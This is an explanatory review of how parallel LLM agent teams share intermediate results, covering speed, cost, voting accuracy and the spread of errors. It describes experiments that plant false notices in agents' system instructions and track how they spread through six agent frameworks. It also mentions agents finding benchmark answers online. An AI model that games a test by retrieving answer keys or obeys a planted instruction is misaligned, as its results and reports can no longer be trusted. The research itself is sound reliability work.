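# Speed and accuracy when parallel LLM agents share their intermediate results

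## Parallel agents, shared state, and how speed and accuracy are measured

A large language model produces text. When run as an agent, it works in steps: it picks an action, such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and picks the next action. A hard question can take an agent twenty steps and more than ten minutes. To save time, several agents, or several teams of agents, can work on the same question at once. Without communication, they repeat much of each other's work, so some designs let them read each other's intermediate results before any of them has finished. The information they hold in common is usually called shared state. It saves time when the results in it are good, but a wrong or useless result can mislead or slow down every agent that reads it.

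In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) ran three teams in parallel on a question from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The question was which countries, according to the World Bank, had gross savings of over 35% of GDP in every year from 2001 to 2010. All three teams could read a common memory. Early in Team 3's attempt, this memory already held a note that the World Bank's savings file was in the working folder, so Team 3 skipped the download and wrote code to process the file. The code crashed because the program expected three columns and one row had seventy. A small trained filter kept the error message out of the common memory.

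A hypothetical example, which did not happen in the experiment, involves an error that doesn't crash anything. In a table seventy columns wide, one team reads a column too far to the left and takes a country's figure for 2000, say 33%, to be its figure for 2001. It writes to the memory that this country fails the test. The other two teams see no reason to redo the calculation, so they drop the country and finish sooner, and all three teams give the same wrong answer. If the teams had worked separately, the other two would quite possibly have read the right column, and a vote at the end would have overruled the mistake.

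When an agent reuses another agent's result, it saves time by not repeating the work, but this also lets mistakes in that result get through.

### How a team works

Each of the three teams followed the design of Magentic-One, a system from Microsoft Research. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (*Magentic-One*, 2024) built it for complex tasks, which they define as those that need, or benefit greatly from, a cycle of planning, acting, observing and reflecting, possibly repeated many times. Acting includes running code, using tools and clicking through websites, not just writing text. Observing must provide information that was not available before.

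A lead agent, the orchestrator, runs the team through two nested loops. In the outer loop, it fills in a *task ledger* with facts it has been given or has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then writes a step-by-step plan as a non-binding guide. In the inner loop, it keeps a *progress ledger* by answering five questions at every turn: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should go next, and what instruction that agent should get. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes two, the orchestrator returns to the outer loop, works out what went wrong, and revises the ledger and the plan. Every agent then clears its context and starts again.

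The orchestrator hands work to four specialists. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which contains no language model, runs them. This division keeps each choice simple, since the orchestrator only has to decide to browse the web, and WebSurfer then decides between clicking and scrolling. The agents take turns, so a single Magentic-One team does one thing at a time. Work happens in parallel when several teams run side by side.

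The task ledger keeps guesses in a separate slot. Fourney and colleagues wanted the team to be able to use the model's uncertain recall without treating it as established. An agent might fall back on a guess only when it is stuck or out of time. Shared state needs the same precaution on a larger scale. The misread savings figure caused harm partly because nothing in memory distinguished it from a verified fact.

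The text a model uses at a given step has to fit into its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Long contexts are a disadvantage even when they fit. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of five independent subtasks. A single agent that does them in sequence still carries the text of the first four when it reaches the fifth, while five agents can each start with a short context. Sharing reduces this benefit, because every entry a worker takes in from the others uses some of the space freed by dividing the work.

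### What workers share, and what can be wrong with it

In the World Bank example, all teams can write to and read from a shared store of entries called a memory bank. The orchestrators see only a short summary of each entry unless they open the full text. Other systems send messages instead. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), parallel lines of reasoning stop at intervals, summarize their progress and pass the summary to some of the others. The method in *Share More, Search Less* (2026) collects findings in a pool, removes duplicates and broadcasts the rest to every worker.

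Files that several agents can edit are also shared state, even in a system with no designed memory. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where several copies of the model can edit one code repository and make conflicting changes. A common budget of tokens, money or time is shared state too, since one agent can hurt the others by overspending, even if it writes nothing false.

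Contamination here means that shared state contains content that makes the agents reading it do worse. (Elsewhere in AI research, the word mostly refers to test answers that have leaked into a model's training data.) The simplest case is false content, such as the misread figure. Checking the content against its source catches the error but repeats some of the work that sharing was supposed to save.

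Content can also go out of date. For example, "the bug is on line 40" becomes false when another agent inserts ten lines above the bug. Checking the entry when it is added to memory won't catch this, because the entry is still correct then. A version number or a second check just before use can help.

Another kind of contamination is clutter, which is content that is true and current but useful to no one. The error message from Team 3's crash was accurate, so a check for correctness would have let it through. Keeping it out takes a judgement about relevance. Clutter wastes space and can also make a model perform worse. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that irrelevant search results sometimes have this effect. Speed and accuracy don't conflict here, because removing clutter leaves agents with less to read and less to be misled by.

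Experiments don't always separate these kinds. When Fioresi and colleagues stored every step in the shared memory, accuracy fell below that of teams with no memory. They attributed this to "irrelevant or misleading information", which combines two causes that need different fixes.

### Measuring speed and cost

Wall-clock time is the time between setting a task and receiving the answer. Fioresi and colleagues include everything in that period: the teams' parallel runs, their tool use, the filter's decisions and the final aggregation, in which a model combines the teams' answers into one. Three teams that run side by side for ten minutes take ten minutes of wall-clock time, although their combined running time is thirty minutes.

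Rate limits and hardware can make the speed of parallel agents hard to measure. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, carried out 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks and compared accuracy and cost, but not speed. They had so many runs going at once that providers' rate limits could have distorted the timings. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, wanted to time three parallel teams on a locally run model, but their machine lacked the memory to serve them all at once. Instead, they ran one team three times in a row and took the shortest run as an estimate of how soon the first of three parallel teams would have finished. This estimate is reasonable only for ideal conditions.

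Cost can be measured in money or in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Users care about money, but prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. Token counts are steadier, but they don't reflect differences in price between models, and one model's tokens can cost a hundred times as much as another's. Users pay for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent typically rereads its context at every step. If ten workers each keep a shared entry of 500 tokens in context for twenty more steps, they read an additional 100,000 tokens in total. At the $2.50 per million input tokens that Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, that single entry costs 25 cents, before any discount for repeated text.

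A parallel system can easily be both faster and more expensive. In Zhang and colleagues' M1-Parallel, three teams work independently, and in one mode all of them stop as soon as the first has an answer. This mode produced answers 1.6 to 1.8 times faster than a single team, at 1.7 to 1.8 times the cost. The cost is higher because all three teams incur costs until the fastest finishes. If that takes about 60% of a single team's average time, the total is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times a single team's cost. Sharing results can offset some of the extra cost if reuse saves more than the extra reading costs.

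### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure is the share of tasks solved, counted on the system's final answer. Work on mathematical reasoning usually reports two others. Suppose a model makes N attempts at a question, and let cᵢ be 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

Pass@1 = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

which is the average correctness of a single attempt, averaged again over all the questions. Majority-vote accuracy, often written Cons@N, takes the most common of the N answers and asks whether that one is correct.

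Pass@1 and majority-vote accuracy can differ widely. If 13 of 32 attempts give the right answer and the other 19 are scattered across half a dozen wrong ones, Pass@1 is 41%, but the vote is right. If those 19 attempts all give the same wrong answer, Pass@1 is still 41%, but the vote is wrong. Voting works as long as the mistakes are scattered, and shared state can lead agents to make the same mistake.

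*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* compared workers that exchange summaries with workers that don't on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with thirty problems, and the benefit of sharing depended heavily on the measure used. Pass@1 rose by 2.9, 9.2 and 12.8 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The accuracy of a majority vote over 32 attempts fell by 3.3 points for the smallest model and rose by 3.3 points for the other two, a difference of one problem in each case. The exchange probably spread good answers from the attempts that had them to the attempts that didn't, which a vote already does at the end. A user who would have taken a vote anyway gains much less from this kind of sharing than the Pass@1 figures suggest.

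### Accuracy against time

Suppose system A solves 50% of tasks in ten minutes each, and system B solves 54% in twenty. B scores higher, but A might reach 57% if it also had twenty minutes, in which case B's advantage came only from its extra time. To check this, one can run each system at several time budgets and plot accuracy against time. The points that no other point beats on both accuracy and time form the Pareto frontier. A method improves on another if it scores higher at the same wall-clock time, which is how *Share More, Search Less* reports its gains from sharing.

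Kapoor and colleagues drew such frontiers for accuracy against cost, which revealed differences that a list of scores would have hidden. On one set of web tasks, two agents differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. The most expensive model tested on each benchmark was on the frontier in only one of nine cases. The frontier also depends on how cost is measured. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it in three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars. Similarly, a system that runs extra teams to finish sooner can do very well when accuracy is plotted against time but poorly when it is plotted against money.

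### The test sets

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions, sorted into three levels by how many steps and tools a person needs to answer them. Each question has one short answer, which a response must match almost exactly. The answers to the test questions are secret, so experiments on parallel teams use the 165 validation questions (53 at level 1, 86 at level 2 and 26 at level 3). In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. By June 2026, the best entry on GAIA's own leaderboard had reached 93.4% on the test questions.

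AssistantBench consists of 214 time-consuming web tasks, such as finding gyms near a certain park with classes before 7 a.m., of which 181 form the test set. Yoran and colleagues give partial credit based on how much the words in an answer overlap with the correct answer, or how close its numbers are. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 200 scores about 0.7 and an answer of 1,000 scores 0. A system's overall score can therefore be higher than the share of tasks it solved. The best system in the original tests scored 25.2%, but only 9.9% of its answers were exactly right.

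The AIME is an American high-school contest with thirty problems a year, all with whole-number answers. HMMT is a student-organised tournament, and the harder half of its problems is about as difficult as the last few on the AIME, according to the ratings Epoch AI uses. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both in 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that the two contests no longer distinguish between the best models but remain useful for smaller models and for testing new methods.

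All of these sets are small. One task at GAIA's third level is worth almost four points of that level's score. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that the same agent can get the same GAIA question right on one run and wrong on the next, because the result depends on live web pages and a long chain of steps. A difference of a point or two between methods therefore means little without repeated runs. Agents also sometimes find the official answers online. Kapoor and colleagues counted eight such cases on AssistantBench, and with a shared memory, one find could give every team the answer.

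## Parallel teams that share nothing until the end

Even when parallel teams exchange no results, users have to choose between speed and accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' M1-Parallel system, a user can take the first answer any team returns, or wait for several and combine them into an answer that is right more often than the first.

The system relies on different routes to the same answer taking different amounts of time. One GAIA question required the coordinates of U.S. presidents' birthplaces. One plan was to scroll through a Wikipedia page for the towns and take their coordinates from the model's own knowledge. Another was to jump to the right section of the page and then search the web for the coordinates. A third was to use a list on a different website and a short Python script, and the team with this plan finished first. The team that relied on web searches noticed that its work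 was long and repetitive, stopped early, and gave a wrong answer. Finishing quickly therefore doesn't show whether a team found a good route or gave up.

### From plans to an answer

A central manager writes one plan for each team, and the teams then work independently. Each is a full Magentic-One team that treats its plan as a suggestion. When a team stops, it reports whether it completed the task and hands over its answer and a log of its steps.

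If a team fails, the manager adds the plan and the log to a list of failed plans, uses that list to write a new plan, and lets the team try again. The list is a small piece of shared state, since one team's failure can influence another's next plan. It contains no finished work to reuse, but it could still mislead the manager. If a plan failed only because a website was down for a minute, the manager might avoid a good approach in later plans.

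Let t₍₁₎ ≤ t₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ t₍ₙ₎ be the teams' finishing times in order, and let cᵢ(t) be the money that team i has cost by time t. If the system stops after k answers, then

time = t₍ₖ₎

cost = c₁(t₍ₖ₎) + c₂(t₍ₖ₎) + … + cₙ(t₍ₖ₎)

Taking the first answer means setting k to 1. Suppose three teams need 4, 7 and 13 minutes, and each costs 10 cents per minute until it finishes or the system stops it.

| Answers awaited | Time | Team-minutes | Cost |
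|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | $1.20 |
| 2 | 7 min | 4 + 7 + 7 = 18 | $1.80 |
| 3 | 13 min | 4 + 7 + 13 = 24 | $2.40 |

One of these teams, picked at random and run alone, would take 8 minutes and cost 80 cents on average. Compared with that, taking the first answer halves the time but costs one and a half times as much, and waiting for all three takes about 1.6 times as long and costs three times as much. The formula also leaves out the time a model needs to read and combine the answers.

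### Results on GAIA

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests in 2025 with GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. When the system took the first answer, five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as a single team, at 2.2 to 2.6 times the cost. Three teams were 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, at 1.6 to 1.8 times the cost, so the two extra teams added little speed. The system solved about as many tasks as a single team did. Solved tasks also finished sooner, so quick failures don't explain the speed-up.

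Waiting for all three teams to finish and having a model combine their answers solved nine more of the 165 tasks (three at level 1, five at level 2, and one at level 3), a gain of 5.5 percentage points. With five teams, the gain was eleven tasks. Running three teams and combining their answers cost 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as running one.

At level 1, the fastest team took 125 seconds on average, the next 202, and the slowest 301, so waiting for every team took 2.4 times as long as taking the first answer. At level 3, the times were 360, 478 and 622 seconds, and waiting for every team took 1.7 times as long. The fastest teams also took fewer steps (5 on average at level 1, against 12 for the slowest), so most of the difference probably came from shorter routes rather than slow websites.

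The method depends on variety among the plans, and Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of getting it. In the first, the manager saw its earlier plans and had to write a different one. In the second, it answered the same prompt several times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. On the level 1 tasks, the first approach took longer, cost more and solved fewer tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the manager added unnecessary steps to make a plan different. The main results above used the first approach, so the second might have done slightly better.

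### Combining the answers

The simplest form of aggregation is a majority vote, which ignores how each team reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues also gave a model the teams' full logs and asked it to judge them. This did at least as well as voting, but still failed some tasks that one of the teams had answered correctly. The aggregating model also has to be good enough. When Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, ran both the teams and the aggregation, it did no better than a single team because its overlong reasoning tended to confuse it. When GPT-4o aggregated the same teams' answers, the result was better than a single team's.

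Newer models show a much larger gap between voting and judging. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran eight independent attempts per question on several benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On BrowseComp, single attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash were right 27% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 33%, and giving a model the eight final answers and asking it for the best solution raised it to 53%. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 59% of the questions.

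A vote does badly here because the right answer is often in the minority. If two attempts out of eight find the right page and three others make the same mistake, the mistake wins the vote, but a model that checks the evidence could still pick the right answer. Lee and colleagues built an aggregator that does this. It starts from the final answers, searches the logs by keyword, and reads only the steps it selects. It scored 56%. Across their six benchmarks, it added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, while summarizing every log first added 41%. The aggregator can't start until all the attempts have finished, so the slowest one still determines most of the wait.

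### How many answers are worth waiting for

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2025), in *Balancing Information Accuracy and Response Timeliness in Networked LLMs*, treat the number of answers as something to optimize. A central processor sends a yes-or-no question to m models and waits for all of them. Each model needs a fixed time t to answer, plus a random network delay that averages 1/μ. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the average wait is

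t + (1/μ) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

Each extra model adds less to the wait than the one before. With t = 1 and μ = 2, the average wait is 1.5 units of time for one model, 2.5 for eleven, and 2.8 for twenty-one.

Let P(m) be the probability that the majority is right, and let S(m) be the average time between correct answers to a user. This time includes waiting for the user's next question, processing other users' questions, and trying again after a wrong answer. They choose m to minimize 1/P(m) + θ × S(m), summed over all users. The weight θ sets how much time matters compared with accuracy. In a simulation with ten users and models that were right 70% to 80% of the time, the best number of models was 21 for θ = 0.1 and 11 for θ = 0.4.

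These numbers depend on the models making their mistakes independently. In a test with seven small models on yes-or-no versions of CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the majority was right 80.4% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 79.8%. The models averaged about 70%, and the formula gives 88% for seven independent models of that accuracy. If extra answers help this much less than the formula predicts, it makes sense to wait for fewer of them.

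### Why a vote needs independent errors

Suppose three teams are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three teams are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time. Suppose instead that sharing results makes the teams all give the same answer every time. The system is then right exactly as often as one team, so sharing has to raise each team's accuracy by almost five points, to 64.8%, just to match the vote of separate teams.

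The vote sets a higher bar when wrong teams give different answers. If only one team is right and the two wrong teams disagree, the vote is a three-way tie, and a random choice picks the right answer a third of the time. If wrong teams never agree, these lucky picks raise the vote's accuracy to 74.4%.

With enough independent teams of this kind, the majority would be right almost every time. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, dropped the assumption of independence and proved that correlated errors put a limit on this. In their model, each question has an ease U that is common to all models, and each model j also has some luck of its own, ξⱼ. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Model j errs when

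√ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

falls below a threshold, which they set so that each model is right with probability α. The correlation ρ determines how much of the outcome depends on the question rather than on luck. With very many models the individual luck cancels out, and the majority errs whenever U is low enough. Even the best way of combining the answers then has an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

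where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For α = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 36%. An unlimited number of such teams would be right 64.0% of the time, which is slightly worse than three independent ones.

### How correlated the errors are

The errors of real models are strongly correlated, even without communication. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, sampled 32 separate attempts per question from small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured the correlation c between one attempt being right and another being right, and converted K attempts into an equivalent number of independent votes:

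K / (1 + (K − 1) × c)

For Qwen2.5-7B, c was about 0.59, so 32 attempts were equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. For the other two models, they were equivalent to about two. If Qwen's attempts had been independent, the majority would have been right almost every time, but it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 79% for a single attempt. The attempts don't influence each other, but they are correlated because some questions are hard for the model every time. Varying the prompts lowered the correlation by 16% on average across five models and twelve benchmarks, but had only small and mixed effects on accuracy, much like the varied plans in M1-Parallel.

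Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on these legal questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

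In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72% of the items, where independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Part of this gap may come from the test, whose items were collected to study human disagreement. The "correct" label is whichever one most of 100 people chose, so several models that make the same "error" may share a defensible reading.

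Communication makes answers still more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer hard arithmetic problems alone and then revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. On a scale where 1 means all agents give the same answer, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78. The accuracy of the team's vote rose by 16 points, but it rose by 18 when each agent reread only its own earlier answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from a second attempt, not from the other agents' answers. Teams that mixed three model families kept more varied answers after the exchange.

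These measurements mean that sharing can beat a vote with a smaller gain in accuracy. Yu and colleagues predict the accuracy of correlated votes with a formula in which each question has its own probability of being answered correctly. For three teams that are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.59, the formula gives a vote accuracy of 60.5%. Sharing would then beat the vote if it raised each team's accuracy by more than half a point. This correlation comes from small models on short mathematics problems, and agents that browse live websites may vary more.

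Sharing can do more harm when a capable model combines the teams' answers by judging the evidence than when the answers are put to a vote, because the model can sometimes recognize a right answer that only one team found. If sharing persuades that team to adopt the majority's wrong answer, the model may have no right answer left to choose.

### The cost of repeated work

Separate teams waste time because they often do the same things. Fioresi and colleagues found that teams repeat each other's web searches, table parsing and code, and that errors cause further retries. For a single team, the effect of sharing on time is

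time with sharing = time without sharing − rediscovery avoided + summarizing + deciding + reading + waiting

"Rediscovery avoided" is the time the team would have spent finding out what another team already knew. Summarizing means turning a result into an entry short enough for others to use, and deciding means judging whether to share it. Reading includes the time a team spends on entries that turn out to be useless. Waiting is zero if teams look at the memory whenever they like, as in Fioresi and colleagues' system, but not if all workers have to stop at the same point to exchange results. Their system summarizes every step, and a small model decides whether to share by answering with one word, yes or no. The system saved much more time than it added.

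Suppose the slowest of the three teams in the earlier example spends 5 of its 13 minutes on work that another team has already done. If sharing eliminates that repeated work but adds 2 minutes of summarizing, deciding, reading and waiting, the team finishes in 10 minutes. The fastest team has less to gain, because it usually gets to each result before the others do. It might save 10 seconds of work but spend 30 seconds on sharing. A user who waits for all three answers would then get them 3 minutes sooner, though the first answer would arrive 20 seconds later.

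Some of the repeated work is useful. Two teams that read the same table separately check each other, although the check is weaker if they tend to misread it in the same way. The time saved by sharing also depends on the reused results being right. If a wrong entry saves a team two minutes of searching but leads it to spend six minutes on the wrong file, the team finishes four minutes later than it would have without sharing.

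## How an error spreads once it is shared

A team that acts on a wrong entry also passes the error on through its own results. In the example of the misread savings figure, Team 2 drops a country because Team 1 read the wrong column. A few steps later, Team 2 posts a list of the countries still in question. The list contains neither the wrong figure nor the country's name, but it depends on the misreading. Team 3 then finds that the two teams' entries agree, so it has less reason to check than when Team 1's entry stood alone.

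All of this agreement comes from a single reading of one column. Suppose each team is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. If three teams agree independently, multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 343 to 27, or about 93% confidence. If two of the teams copied the first, confidence should stay at 70%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated a method that counts copied reports as independent, and its probability estimates quickly got worse as the number of copies grew.

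Language models can make this mistake in discussion. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. At first, four leaned towards the right answer, and no agent was more than 63% confident. Three rounds later, the group had settled on the wrong answer and was more confident than at the start. The discussion had produced only one weak explanation, which the agents kept repeating, and one agent justified its answer by citing "convergent explanations".

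*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models discount exact repetitions. Team 2's list isn't an exact repetition, so models may well not discount it. Models also adopted a wrong answer more often if they had already found it plausible. Workers that run the same model tend to find the same wrong answers plausible, so they are poor at catching each other's errors.

### One message, one reader

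Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured a single step of this process, using errors that the models made on their own. One agent drafted an answer, and a second agent read the draft along with the source material and gave the final answer. Across five models and five test sets, the second agent could answer 2,667 questions correctly without the draft. It got 297 of them (11%) wrong once it saw the draft. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, its new answer was the same wrong answer as in the draft.

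The 11% is an average over right and wrong drafts. For wrong drafts alone, the loss can be much larger. On a set of database queries, GPT-4o-mini received 92 wrong drafts. It could answer 17 of these questions correctly by itself, but only 6 with the drafts.

Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no measurable difference, and letting the second agent answer before it saw the draft didn't protect it from the draft's errors either. When the agent wrote out its reasoning, it usually cited the right evidence and then gave the draft's answer anyway. The drafts also helped the second agent correctly answer some questions it would otherwise have got wrong, so the net effect was only −0.6 percentage points. This result applies to agents that already have the evidence, which a team doesn't have when it reads a shared entry to skip the search.

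### A model of the spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how one false claim moves through a whole team. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or would no longer hold without it, so Team 2's list of countries would count. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The transmission rate β is the probability that one agent holding the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that a holder drops the claim, whether through correction, outside checking or forgetting. Then

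sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The first term is the chance that agent i already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim but adopts it now. Πⱼ multiplies over all the agents that i reads, and the bracket is the probability that at least one of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.37, one holder passes the claim to a reader 37% of the time, and two holders do so 1 − 0.63² = 60% of the time. Much as Team 3 did, the equation treats the two as independent attempts even if one holder copied the other.

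Coverage is the average of sᵢ(t) over all agents. If coverage stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds, the team has reached a false consensus.

While few agents hold the claim, the bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. The number of holders then tends to grow by a factor of

1 − δ + β × ρ

per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of the graph that shows who reads whom. The claim spreads if this factor is above 1, which is the same as β × ρ > δ.

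The spectral radius is the factor by which numbers grow per round, in the long run, in the following process. Every agent starts with the number 1, and in each round it replaces its number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. If five agents all read each other, each one adds up four equal numbers, so the factor is 4. In a star, a central agent and four others read each other, but the four don't read one another. The numbers then quadruple every two rounds, so the factor is 2. In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0 in the first round. The zeros then move down the chain until every number is 0, so the spectral radius is 0.

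For five agents that all read each other, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The growth factor is 0.975 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.455, or about 2.46. If one agent starts with the claim, the equation gives:

| Round | First holder | Each of the other four | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 37% | 49% |
| 2 | 96% | 73% | 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 91% | 92% |

The first round multiplies coverage by 2.455. Growth then slows because more and more of the messages reach agents that already hold the claim.

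### What the growth condition predicts

The condition β × ρ > δ gives the wrong prediction for one of the graphs that Xie and colleagues tested. Their appendix defines the "layered" arrangement as a one-way chain of five agents, so its spectral radius is 0 and the condition rules out growth, but coverage reached 92%. The full update equation does predict this spread. With the values fitted for the chain (β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005) and a claim that starts with the first agent, coverage rises from 20% to 38%, 57%, 75% and 93% over four rounds. The claim travels down the chain once and reaches nearly every agent. The condition only covers claims that can return to agents that held them earlier and keep growing.

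The condition also does little to rank the other graphs. If every link counts as 1, any graph with a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, and any graph without one has a spectral radius of 0. The fitted values ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 for β and from 0 to 0.025 for δ. With these values, the condition only distinguishes graphs that contain a loop from graphs that don't. Xie and colleagues also tested the chain with randomly drawn backward links, which can only raise the spectral radius, but coverage ended at 0.82, lower than in the plain chain.

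*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) reports a similar result with a related spectral measure. Agents based on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, updated a short record over twelve steps. By that measure, the chain was the most stable arrangement, but it built up about 1.7 times as much error as a star or a fully connected group. Every agent makes small mistakes, and a chain passes them on without averaging them. The other two arrangements combined four agents' answers at each step, which roughly halves random error but takes several times as many model calls.

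The fitted values are weak evidence about real errors. Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword and counted an agent as a holder if its output contained that exact string. No agent has a reason to dispute a codeword, so δ reflects how often agents left it out, not how often they corrected a mistake. Once all five agents had produced the codeword, the researchers counted them as holders for the rest of the trial, which hides any later recovery. The fit also started every agent at the average coverage of the first round, so it contains no information about where the codeword began. Xie and colleagues ran twenty trials of five rounds for each graph. They describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

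Even if the rates were right, crossing the threshold would only make an outbreak more likely. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) presents a similar model in which an agent can also reject a claim before passing it on. Its growth number is the average number of new holders that each holder produces, and the threshold is 1. In simulations with 32 agents, outbreaks (at least seven agents holding the claim) occurred in 4.6% of runs when the growth number was 0.64 and in 19.6% when it was 1.2.

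They used the model to estimate how many links a team should have. More links let an agent compare more opinions, but they also spread more errors. If each agent is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. In their example, a holder exposes each neighbour to the claim 0.12 times on average. If a third of these exposures lead to adoption, the growth number reaches 1 at 25 neighbours, so 16 to 24 neighbours give the required accuracy while keeping the growth number below 1. If two thirds lead to adoption, the growth number passes 1 at 13 neighbours, and no number of links meets both requirements. The range is probably narrower for real models, because their errors are correlated.

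The result changes if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers. Adding links then weakens each one, and the growth number stays the same. In a shared memory, every additional reader gets the whole entry, so this limit doesn't apply.

In a small test with six copies of grok-4.3, an average of 0.67 direct neighbours adopted a planted false claim when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. That is a third of the exposed neighbours in every case, but the design fixed this rate. Each agent saw one reliability figure for its own information and another for the incoming report, and the model followed the higher figure in every decision. The test therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't measure how readily a model accepts another agent's report.

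### A planted error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested six common frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents in each. They planted the error by adding a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted it in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, average adoption was 89.2%. Several teams included a reviewer, but this didn't stop the spread. Adoption rose one agent at a time in chains, jumped in star-shaped teams once the coordinator had adopted the notice, and was complete within about three steps in group chats.

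These figures are probably close to a worst case, because the planted notice was in the agent's system-level instructions, which models generally treat as authoritative. When Xie and colleagues instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it almost never reached the team's final product. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics, where it did in 46.7% of runs. An error in an ordinary memory entry should therefore spread less reliably than the planted notice did, unless the agents reading the memory treat it as authoritative.

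In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a central coordinator, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error planted at the coordinator reached all the agents, while one planted at a worker reached 9.7% of them in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In a team of four, one agent holding the error would already be 25%, so the worker that received it probably often didn't use it.

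The propagation model doesn't reproduce this gap. With the values fitted for a five-agent star (β = 0.67 and δ = 0), it predicts that an error starting at a leaf reaches 86% coverage after three rounds. The model uses the same β for every link, but in practice a worker probably follows its coordinator's instructions more readily than the coordinator accepts a worker's report.

In Magentic-One, a wrong fact in the orchestrator's task ledger can affect the whole team, because the plan and all the instructions depend on it. A shared memory can give any worker's mistake a similar reach. A mistake by WebSurfer would normally have to get past its own orchestrator to affect other teams, but once it is in a memory that every team reads, all the orchestrators see it directly.

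### The cost of late correction

Xie and colleagues measured how much erroneous context had built up before a correction arrived. A correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds' worth, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. The amount is bound to be higher the later a correction arrives, and it doesn't show whether the late corrections worked.

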